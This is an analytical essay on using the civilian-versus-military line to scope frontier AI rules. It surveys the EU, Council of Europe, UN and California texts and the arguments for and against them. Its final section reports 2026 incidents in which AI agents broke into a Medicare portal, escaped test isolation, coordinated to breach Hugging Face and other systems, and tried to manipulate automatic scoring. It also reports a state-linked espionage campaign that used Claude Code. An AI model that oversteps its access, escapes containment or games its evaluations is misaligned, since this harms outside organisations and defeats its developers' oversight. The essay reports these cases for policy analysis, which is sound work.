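# Civilian versus Military as the Boundary for Governing Frontier AI Risk

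## What a scope rule is, and where current AI rules exclude the military

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which can pose serious risks to public safety. Several governments now have laws on these models, and researchers and diplomats have proposed international bodies to oversee them. Many of these laws and proposals cover civilian AI but exclude military AI. But a company's chatbot and an army's planning tool may run on the same model, so anyone drafting or judging such a rule has to know what counts as "civilian".

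*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a global certification body, defines frontier AI models as both broad and dangerous. Developers train them on wide-ranging data so that they are useful across many tasks, and their capabilities are sufficient to threaten public safety. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* also emphasizes breadth, describing large systems that people reuse across many applications. This breadth makes it hard to separate military models from civilian ones, because developers intend a model for nearly every use and nobody can tell from the training run what the finished model is for.

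The catastrophic harms at issue can come from misuse, misalignment or accidents. In misuse, someone deliberately uses a model to help cause mass harm, for example by making a pathogen or attacking a power grid. In misalignment, the system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend. Accidents can happen without a malicious user or a misaligned system, when a model gives a wrong answer, or a tool built on it fails, in a place where the error kills people.

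California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on frontier developers, puts numbers on "catastrophic". The bar, in the summary of Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), is one incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or that does upwards of $1 billion of damage to property. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, lists the routes to such an incident that the law recognises:

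- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The weapons route is misuse, the evasion route is misalignment, and an unsupervised cyberattack could be either. An accident that involves neither a crime nor an AI escaping control seems to fit nowhere on the list. So even a statute about catastrophe can leave out an ordinary cause of catastrophe, regardless of how it treats the military.

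### Trigger, duty, carve-out

A scope rule is the clause that determines which systems, developers or uses a law or agreement covers. It usually begins with a trigger, a measurable fact that brings a system under the rule, such as a test result or the amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model). Once a model meets the trigger, duties apply. According to CalMatters, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk and to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that the law requires developers to report major incidents and protects whistleblowers, but argues that transparency alone is not enough. In the EU, providers of general-purpose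 models must similarly notify the European Commission of models with systemic risk, report serious incidents and submit a safety and security framework.

A carve-out removes something, such as national defence, from what a rule would otherwise cover. How much it removes depends on where the drafters put it. A carve-out at the front of a law can exempt a whole system from every duty. One inside a definition may remove only one kind of risk from the list that a developer has to assess, while the developer and the model both stay covered. Two laws that "exempt defence" can therefore differ a great deal in what they exclude.

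The boundary of a rule, or of an exemption from it, can depend on three kinds of fact. A *user line* depends on who builds or uses the system, such as a company, a ministry, or an intelligence service. A *purpose line* depends on what people use the system for, so the same army can fall on both sides if it uses AI to schedule hospital appointments and to choose targets. A *property line* depends on the model itself, such as what it can do in a test, how much compute its training took, or how far it acts without a person's approval.

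These lines call for different evidence, which becomes available at different times. An inspector can measure a model before anyone has bought it, and can usually find out who built it. Its purpose becomes clear only once someone uses it, and may change a week later. Trager and colleagues also point out, in a note on misuse, that searching software for vulnerabilities is legitimate work at a security firm and misuse in other hands, and that nothing at the technical level reliably separates the two. If the line depends on the user, the drafter must also say whether the builder or the user of a frontier model counts, since they are often different organisations.

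### Two meanings of "civilian AI"

Trager and colleagues show how easily different ways of separating civilian from military AI can be confused. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than firms, for meeting minimum safety standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. The scheme covers only civilian AI, but the paper gives "civilian" two meanings, and the scheme's reach depends on which one applies.

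One definition depends on who builds the system. It counts all AI as civilian except what is "built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes", and gives the military and intelligence services as examples. This definition appears in the executive summary and in a note to the introduction. The other definition, in the sentence of the introduction's main text right after that note, distinguishes civilian AI from state or military AI by "the application context of the technology". The two definitions usually give the same answer. For example, a bank's fraud model is civilian under both, and a cruise-missile guidance system that a government laboratory wrote is military under both.

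These scope rules give different results for the most common arrangement in the field. For example, a company might train a general-purpose model with its own money and sell access to banks and hospitals, then later license a copy to a defence ministry, which runs it on a closed network to plan operations.

If a scope rule classifies the model by who built it, the model is civilian even on the ministry's network, because no state authority directed its construction. The civilian regulator's standards, including incident reporting, would then apply inside the ministry. States usually don't want a civilian regime to do this.

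A rule based on application context treats the bank's copy as civilian and the ministry's copy as military, even though the two files may be identical. The developer would still have to meet any pre-release duties, because the model has civilian customers. But if the ministry's copy behaved dangerously, civilian regulators would have no right to be told, even though every hospital using the model would have the same flaw in its copy.

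If the ministry then trains its copy further on classified data, the answer under the builder definition may change, because a state body may now have built something for a sensitive purpose. The definition leaves open whether further training counts as building. Trager and colleagues remark elsewhere that systems built on top of large models can transform what those models can do and so require regulation, which suggests that the modified copy is a new system with a new builder. It is similarly unclear whether the state's authority over the work is "direct" when a company builds a model to a ministry's order under a defence contract.

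The definitions also conflict in the opposite direction. If an intelligence service builds a model and a health ministry adopts it some years later to read scans, the model is military when classified by its builder but civilian when classified by its context of use. Under the second definition, civilian rules would protect patients.

The paper's main reason for dealing with civilian AI first is that private firms build most frontier models, which fits the builder definition. The context definition is closer to how lawyers have written exclusions. If a drafter borrows the phrase "civilian AI" without choosing between the two, whoever interprets the text will have to decide whether it covers a licensed model.

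### What the current exclusions follow

Of the four texts below, the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the United Nations mandate draw the line by purpose, each in different words. California's law draws it by user, and none of the four makes the builder decisive.

**The EU AI Act.** Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that people market, deploy or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "regardless of the type of entity" involved (quoted from *Article 2*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision). The exclusion can therefore cover a private contractor's system, and it doesn't automatically cover a defence ministry's. Because it applies only "where and in so far" as a system meets this test, the same system can be out of scope for one use and in scope for another.

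The Commission's original proposal excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", according to *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) by ECNL, a European centre for non-profit law. Under that wording, software developed only for an army might have stayed exempt because of its origin, even after a police force took it over. The final text narrows the exemption by dropping "developed", but also broadens it by extending the exempt purposes from military ones to defence and national security.

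Recital 24, in the Act's preamble, gives the reasons for the clause. For military and defence purposes, the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the particular nature of national and common defence policy, and the place of public international law in that field. These reasons concern who has the power to legislate, and include no finding that military AI is less dangerous or that some other regime already controls it.

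There are two reasons to think that a general-purpose model sold to both civilian and military customers stays covered. First, its purpose is not exclusively military. Second, Article 2(1), reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 2*, lists providers of "general-purpose AI models" separately from providers of AI systems, while the military exclusion covers only systems. The recital supports this reading because, according to *AI governance for defense and national security*, a guide from the compliance vendor Modulos, it brings mixed-purpose systems back into scope, along with military systems later reused for other purposes. In the licensing case, the company therefore has duties as a model provider, while the ministry has none for its defence use.

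The text is unclear on the harder case of a model that a company makes for only one ministry. Since the exclusion refers only to systems, one could argue that the duties on models still apply. But Article 2(3) also reserves the member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body they entrust with the task, and a government would surely invoke that.

The boundary of "national security" is also unclear. Police work on public security remains under the Act, but an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, stresses that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. The analysis also leaves open that a future court ruling could bring the exception back into line with earlier case law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the latest set of amendments, adopted on 8 July 2026, rewrites paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and adds a paragraph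 13, but leaves the national security exception in paragraph 3 unchanged.

**The Council of Europe convention.** The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. According to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, including three from Council member states. Article 3 contains two security exemptions. Under paragraph 2, a state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to, and those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Paragraph 4 excludes defence without conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

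The Council of Europe (2024) published an explanatory report alongside the treaty. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but it traces the sentence on defence to the Council's founding statute, which has always excluded defence from the Council's work. So here too the exclusion comes from limits on what the institution may do. The report adds that international law still applies to AI in national defence, but this refers to other treaties and creates no duties under this one.

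Both carve-outs appear to depend on the purpose of the activity. The report is explicit about this for national security, where the exemption applies whatever type of entity carries out the activity, but only so far as the activity relates to protecting national security interests. "Dual use" systems, which have both civilian and military applications, remain under the convention in so far as they are intended for other purposes. The report has no matching sentence for national defence. The natural reading is that the same division applies, so a company's model would be covered when a hospital uses it and exempt when a ministry uses it for defence, but that is an inference from the neighbouring paragraph.

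The convention has no separate rule for contractors. It binds public authorities and "private actors acting on their behalf", so a firm is covered when it works for a ministry of transport but not when it works for a ministry of defence on a defence matter. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the national security clause as a blanket exemption and argues that the lack of clarity is more serious because private companies play such a large part in developing and deploying these systems. "Blanket" slightly overstates the exemption, given the conditions in paragraph 2, but would be a fair description of paragraph 4.

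Another exclusion in the same article may matter as much for frontier models. Paragraph 3 excludes research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exclusion alone would often put a civilian laboratory's unreleased model outside the convention. According to an EU document at EU Monitor, the AI Act will be the main law implementing the convention in the EU. The document also sets the two national security exclusions side by side.

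**The UN panel and dialogue.** In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other stakeholders. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, gives the panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Neither body can impose anything on a developer. A scope rule here determines what the panel's experts may assess and what the Dialogue's participants may discuss.

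The work of both bodies is "limited to the non-military domain" and does not refer to AI for military purposes. This limit appears in the preamble but not in any operative paragraph. An earlier draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) stated that the resolution did not cover "the development or use" of AI for military purposes. The adopted text omits "development" and "use" and does not define "domain", so it draws the boundary by purpose without giving details.

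The panel can presumably consider a commercial general-purpose model, including research on whether it would help a terrorist group make a pathogen. Research on whether the same model would help a state's weapons programme seems to count as AI for military purposes, and so to fall outside the panel's scope, although the experiments might be the same.

Military AI has a separate UN General Assembly resolution, which mirrors the civilian one. In resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, the states declare that the text "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* quotes more of the clause, which covers the whole life cycle of AI capabilities "applied in the military domain", from pre-design and development to decommissioning. If an army adopts a company's model,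 the model's development could equally be said to belong to both processes or to neither, since the company was doing nothing military and the army did not develop it. The Assembly could settle the point at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, when it may reconsider the terms of reference of the panel and the dialogue.

**California's SB 53** has the smallest carve-out of the four. One line in its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risk from "Lawful activity of the federal government" (enacted text of September 2025, at Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025). According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the line was added by amendment, along with exemptions for information that is already public and for losses in the value of equity.

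The exemption depends on who is using the AI. It does not mention defence, so it covers a lawful federal health programme as much as an air force. It does not cover a foreign defence ministry, even an allied one, or any state government agency. It exempts federal activity only if that activity is lawful, a condition that the other texts lack in this form. It leaves the courts to decide whether a contractor working to federal orders is engaged in "activity of the federal government".

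A model sold to both civilian and military customers stays covered, and so does the company that sells it. The company must still publish its framework and report incidents, even if the Pentagon is a customer. Its assessments may leave out only particular sources of harm, such as a federal laboratory's use of the model in lawful nuclear-weapons work, or a lawful military cyber operation with no person supervising each step.

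It is less clear whether the exemption covers misalignment inside a federal deployment. If a model on a military network evades its user's control, the evasion is hardly a government activity. On that reading, the developer must still treat it as a catastrophic risk and plan for it. A developer could reply that the deployment was lawful federal activity and that the evasion resulted from it. That reply seems weaker, because it would extend an exemption for what the government does to anything that happens on its computers.

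## Reasons for governing civilian AI separately

The EU and the Council of Europe leave defence out of their AI rules because their own powers are limited. A drafter without those limits needs another reason to separate civilian AI from military AI. Trager and colleagues give the fullest one. They concede that militaries control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, that armed forces can compete far more fiercely than firms, and that states that have fallen behind may have the strongest incentive to cut corners on safety. They would still regulate civilian AI first, for three reasons.

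### Why start with companies

Private firms lead AI development, whereas nuclear weapons and the internet came out of state programmes. Industry produced the overwhelming majority of cutting-edge AI models in 2022, when US firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government invested an estimated $3 billion. If the most advanced systems appear in companies first, the serious risks should appear there first too.

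Civilian regulation also looked feasible in 2023, when Trager and colleagues were writing. Governments in all the leading AI states were discussing domestic AI laws, and other industries had working models of international oversight, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Both audit countries rather than companies. The share of countries complying with the Task Force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, although Trager and colleagues admit that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell. States and firms also seemed to have compatible interests. States with strong AI industries want safe products and open markets, other states want safety and access, and firms would rather follow one set of rules than many.

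The third reason is that arms control is slow and often fails. Trager and colleagues want military AI governed too, but they don't want to delay rules for companies until that happens.

Proponents of separate civilian rules also argue that these rules would eventually shape military practice. Armed forces build most of their technology on civilian components and supply chains, so safer components should make for safer military systems. Civilian standards could become the "de facto standard" by which people judge military AI. Regulators would also gain experience with technical monitoring that they could later adapt for armed forces.

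Limiting governance to civilian AI makes agreement easier, as the proposed International AI Organization shows. National regulators would inspect the laboratories, so a state with frontier firms would not have to open them to international inspectors who might pass secrets to rivals. In one version, the national regulator would license frontier models above a compute threshold (10^24 FLOP, for example), the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Before building a model, developers would have to describe its training data and hardware. Few defence ministries would accept these requirements from a civilian agency, and a treaty that imposed them would probably lose the states whose participation matters most.

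However, because the regime excludes military AI, a state-run data centre that trains a military model would need no licence, and the regime could lose track of any chips that went there. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could track the chips used for civilian AI, and that this information might help later efforts on military AI. If manufacturers had sold more chips than licensed centres had declared, the difference might show how many were unaccounted for.

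They also qualify their claim about feasibility. The great powers share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and in safe aviation, but their interests diverge on AI. Some could use monitoring to learn what a rival's best firms can do. Limiting governance to civilian AI reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a frontier company's secrets also have military value.

### Governing AI sector by sector

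Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, start from what kind of technology AI is. They argue against proposals for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. AI, on their account, differs from nuclear technology in three ways:

- It is a general-purpose technology, and its most common uses will probably be commercial ones and military ones that involve no weapon, such as decision support.
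- It has no scarce input like plutonium or enriched uranium that suppliers can withhold. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them in large numbers, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.
- Its strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position.

They conclude that governments should upgrade the institutions that already oversee each field of use. Their models include the US Food and Drug Administration, ICAO, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

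Horowitz and Kahn's reasoning supports a civilian-military line only indirectly, because it would separate many uses of AI, not just military from civilian. They list weapon testing alongside bank loans and consumer safety as fields with their own rules. Unlike Trager and colleagues, they prefer upgrading existing institutions to creating new frameworks. If they are right about chips, the export controls that the International AI Organization might use would leak. The organization's import ban would be less affected, because it depends on tracing the AI in a product and not on keeping chips scarce.

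A purely sectoral approach can miss risks from general-purpose models because a sector regulator usually sees only an application. A medical regulator can judge software that reads scans, but it has no obvious reason to test whether the model underneath could help someone make a pathogen. Someone making a pathogen wouldn't seek a regulator's approval either. Horowitz and Kahn reply that it is still uncertain whether this risk is real or hypothetical. They add that AI is only one of several things that could make such weapons easier to acquire. Having more physics PhDs could do the same, they argue, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons.

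The disagreement depends on *uplift*, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had. Sector regulators can handle most of the remaining risk if uplift is small, but if it is large, somebody has to examine the model itself, whichever sector buys it. Horowitz and Kahn leave some room for the latter case when they allow that a future breakthrough in superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, which would weaken their third contrast.

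### The case for a stricter military regime

A different argument for separation is that civilian rules would be too weak for the military. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Sullivan (2026), a law professor at the US Military Academy, first describes how civilian institutions discover their mistakes. If a chatbot invents a legal citation, the judge notices. If a hiring tool discriminates, the rejected applicants sue. Firms suffer the consequences of such errors, so they adopt new tools cautiously. Sullivan argues that three features of military life weaken this feedback.

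One reason to govern civilian AI separately is that competition rewards militaries for adopting AI early. In its AI Acceleration Strategy, the Pentagon tells staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than using imperfectly aligned AI. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

Another is that other people bear the consequences. Taxpayers fund the failed projects, and civilians in war zones suffer the worst errors. Sullivan points out that civilians can be harmed even when the software works and everyone obeys the law. Commanders must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage for each strike separately. A system that finds many more lawful targets can therefore raise total civilian deaths without any strike breaking the rule.

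The third reason is secrecy. Classification keeps performance data from independent researchers, and courts tend to defer to the executive on national security. After a strike, even insiders often can't establish what happened. Sullivan concludes that governance tools built for slow adoption and outside review may fail when applied to military AI. He wants legal requirements that apply from the design stage, stronger review before deployment, and oversight that can work under secrecy.

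The argument is plausible, but Sullivan's cases illustrate it more than they test it. He acknowledges that it is unknown how well Israel's targeting systems performed in Gaza, and secrecy would make evidence of failure hard to find even if failures were common. The contrast with civilian life is also weaker for catastrophic risks than for everyday ones. Lawsuits and bad publicity correct errors that happen often and leave someone able to complain. They do much less to prevent a model from helping someone make a pathogen for the first time, and a company may get little more feedback about that kind of harm than an army does.

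Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, examine *risk thresholds*, the levels of risk above which somebody must act. In established safety engineering, society decides how much risk it will tolerate in a particular application, and engineers must then show that the system stays within that limit. At the strictest of the four grades they reproduce, a safety function may fail no more than once in 10,000 times it is needed. They argue that AI companies have replaced this process with general tests of what a model can do, and have used talk of an arms race with China to justify rapid military adoption. Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to create a framework for evaluating these models, also tested for capabilities. It ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation.

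Their remedy is for defence agencies to apply their existing safety standards to each application. That supports keeping military rules strict, but not creating a separate AI treaty. Some of their evidence counts against separation. They warn that commercial models are not kept separate enough from the models inside military systems, so an attacker who tampers with the commercial models may compromise the military ones. They also observe that military and civilian safety standards set precedents for each other. Trager and colleagues expect good civilian rules to improve military practice, but by this reasoning lax military practice could just as well lower civilian standards.

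### How the premises look in 2026

Private firms still build the models that militaries want. Sullivan reports that the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic in mid-2025, and has since deployed frontier AI tools to millions of personnel. A military with a better model of its own would have little reason to buy from four competing companies, although a secret state programme could exist.

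State spending is now much higher than the 2022 figure suggests, though most of the new money is for purposes other than AI. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance initiative, according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). That is more than US firms invested in AI in 2022, but it mostly covers buying drones, defending against them and supplying forces under attack. Only $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants roughly $50 billion more for autonomous and robotic systems through reconciliation, a separate budget procedure. Congress had not approved it by mid-October, and the House had proposed a far smaller defence package, as MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports.

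These sums show how quickly a state could try to overtake the companies in frontier models, though not that any state is doing so. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the whole request at about $1.07 trillion, so the Pentagon's reliance on private developers looks like a choice it could reverse. Trager and colleagues themselves wrote that the private sector was ahead "at least for now".

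Arms control has been as slow as they expected. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. They did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement that year, and one campaigner said it was the fourteenth year of talks. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

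News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) gives a more favourable account. Government experts now have a mandate to develop an instrument, and they may recommend that it become a binding protocol. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate one. The consensus rule therefore seems to explain part of the delay, and a forum that decided by vote might move faster, though perhaps without the major military powers. Because the talks concern weapons that choose their own targets, even a strong treaty could leave out a frontier model that plans operations or searches for software vulnerabilities.

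The EU and California have passed laws that cover frontier developers, so domestic civilian regulation was feasible. International regulation has gone more slowly. Trager and colleagues wanted states to agree on the structure of a regime within six months of a global summit, but three years later the organisation they proposed doesn't exist, and the UN's new panel and dialogue can't impose requirements on developers. Internationally, the difference in feasibility between civilian regulation and arms control is therefore smaller than their argument assumed.

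The claim that civilian rules will reach the military has the least support. Sullivan describes the clearest test so far, a dispute over the limits Anthropic placed on the use of its models under its military contract. On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk because of those limits. Less than 24 hours later, US forces reportedly used Anthropic's model, Claude, as they began operations in Iran.

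This is one dispute with one government, and the limits came from a company's contract terms rather than public law. It suggests that a military buyer will resist restrictions on how it uses a model. It is weaker evidence about safety work done before the sale. If a civilian regulator makes a developer fix a dangerous flaw during training, the ministry's copy should have the fix too, even if the ministry rejects the regulator's authority. Civilian regulation could therefore still influence military models through the supply chain after a dispute like this one. A de facto standard is more fragile, because the military has to agree to be held to it.

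### Civilian first and civilian only

A drafter can use these arguments to defend two different policies. A "civilian first" policy has governments regulate companies now and deal with armed forces as soon as they can, while a "civilian only" policy keeps military AI outside the rule indefinitely.

Trager and colleagues mostly defend civilian regulation as a first step towards regulating military AI, and they say in a note that work on military AI is urgent and should go on in parallel. But they also argue that the two need separate governance processes. In a shorter summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack say they leave out military systems because they expect them to need "a distinct regulatory approach". A reader could take that as support for a permanent boundary between civilian and military governance.

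The three reasons for governing civilian AI separately don't justify permanently excluding military systems. Private firms lead development, which is a reason to regulate them but not a reason to lift their duties when they sell to a defence ministry. Feasibility is a reason to start with what states will accept today, but what they will accept may change. The slowness of arms control is a good reason not to wait for it, but it also makes a permanent exclusion riskier, because the talks that are supposed to cover the excluded systems may produce nothing binding for years.

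To justify a lasting boundary, its defenders would need different evidence, showing that catastrophic harm rarely comes from military AI, that other rules already control that harm, or that the civilian rule would work badly for military AI. Sullivan's essay supports the third claim. But he argues for more oversight of military AI, and a drafter could add that oversight while keeping the duties of the company that built the model.

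Anyone who defends excluding military AI as "civilian first" should be able to point to a clause that provides for the next step, such as a fixed review date or a duty to reopen the question. The UN resolution on the scientific panel comes close, since it allows for an optional review of the panel's terms, but the General Assembly would not have to discuss military AI in that review.

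## Whether catastrophic harm follows the civilian-military line

Leaving military AI out of a frontier rule makes most sense if military AI rarely causes catastrophes, or causes them in ways that need different rules. For general-purpose models there is a simple argument against both ideas:

1. A model acquires its dangerous knowledge, and any tendency to act against its developer's intentions, during training.
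2. Training usually happens before the developer knows who all the users will be.
3. The developer then supplies the same model to civilian and military users.
4. So a user's civilian or military status doesn't predict how dangerous the model is.

The third premise seems to hold for now, because the Pentagon buys from companies that also sell to the public, although a defense ministry could order its own model or further train its copy of a commercial one. The first premise is more doubtful. A model might be harmless until somebody sets it up carelessly, and then the people running it would be the cause of the harm, so whether they are civilian or military could matter.

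The conclusion also concerns only the hazard in the model. Whether that hazard leads to harm depends partly on what users want and what they connect the model to, and armies differ from hospitals in both respects.

The evidence consists of one experiment in biology, one espionage campaign and a series of incidents in 2026. None of the incidents comes near SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, but they show how such harm could start and who would notice it.

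### Biological misuse

Horowitz and Kahn doubted that AI adds much to the danger of biological weapons. The best public test of how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and were taught only safety and, briefly, how to use AI. All of them had the internet. A group of 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, while the other 76 did not.

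The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. It gave an estimated uplift of 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a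 moderate benefit, no benefit or a slight handicap.

The null result on the core tasks is weak evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%, and so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The upper end of the interval is more informative, because it makes an uplift of much more than two and a half times on a typical task unlikely for these models and users. One reason may be that the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors a novice can't easily spot. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

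The trial can't settle what newer models do. Most of the models used were on sale by June 2025, and developers have since released several generations. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate worst-case risk or the effect of adding tools that automate laboratory work. In other respects the trial was easier than reality, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. Horowitz and Kahn's doubt is therefore reasonable for novices with mid-2025 models. The question is still open for the models of late 2026, and a drafter shouldn't treat the trial as evidence that they are safe.

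The trial also bears on the fourth step of the argument. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who already know the field get more from a model, because they can judge its answers and ask better follow-up questions. If so, the user's skill matters. A trained virologist would presumably get the same help in an army laboratory, a university or a terrorist group. Skill is somewhat correlated with state employment, since a state weapons programme can hire virologists, but such a programme would also need the help less.

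User status could also affect risk by determining which safeguards a model has. The researchers got the models without classifiers, so a supplier can evidently decide which customers get these filters. A defence ministry might ask for a copy with fewer filters than the public version. The military copy would then be more dangerous, so military status would be a poor reason to exempt it.

### A state using a commercial product

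Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company noticed on its service in mid-September 2025 and the group behind it, which the company named GTG-1002. According to a news summary of the findings, SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. The tool did 80–90% of the work of the intrusions, and Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

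Both the attribution and the percentage come from Anthropic, which is not a neutral source because it sells AI and advertises its vigilance. But if the attribution is right, the case doesn't fit neatly on either side of the line. A private company built the model for ordinary customers, and many of the targets were private firms, but the user was spying for a state.

A civilian-only rule would cover the developer of the model used in this attack, but not the operators. Anthropic would fall under either definition of "civilian AI", since it trained the model and sold it to the public. SB 53 would also still require developers to consider this kind of attack, because the operators weren't working for the US government. Anthropic was the party able to stop them, and The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* describes how it banned the accounts,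 told the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies. It could do so only because the group was using its servers, and it would have seen nothing if the group had run a similarly capable model on its own machines.

Hostile intent isn't confined to states, either. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites an earlier Anthropic report of criminals using Claude to steal personal data on a large scale and extort the victims. Spies and extortionists can want the same help from a model, and a regulator who wants to limit that help has to deal with the model's supplier in both cases.

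According to Boulanin and colleagues, the line has also affected diplomacy. Talks on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, largely left out how people could turn civilian AI into a weapon, because military uses were outside their scope. The main forums on military AI have concentrated on what armed forces develop. As a result, both can miss civilian products that end up in a conflict. This has already happened with small drones. DJI, the largest maker of commercial drones, opposes any combat use of its products, yet fighters have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine and elsewhere.

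### Agents that broke into other organisations' systems

The 2026 incidents are a better test of the first premise, because nobody meant to do harm. They involved AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The developers were training or testing the agents, and no customer was involved yet.

On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria, Australia. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, it was supposed to use public statistics. When it couldn't get the figures, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, that OpenAI found no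 evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

The largest case came in July, when OpenAI was testing several models on very difficult cybersecurity problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have been isolated began to cooperate and got onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale, also took part.

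OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate one week of these events. The two organisations counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, about 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents already had answers to the test problems and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make it accept those answers.

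OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs. Three Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident was in April. In the most serious, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems before the hosting site removed it.

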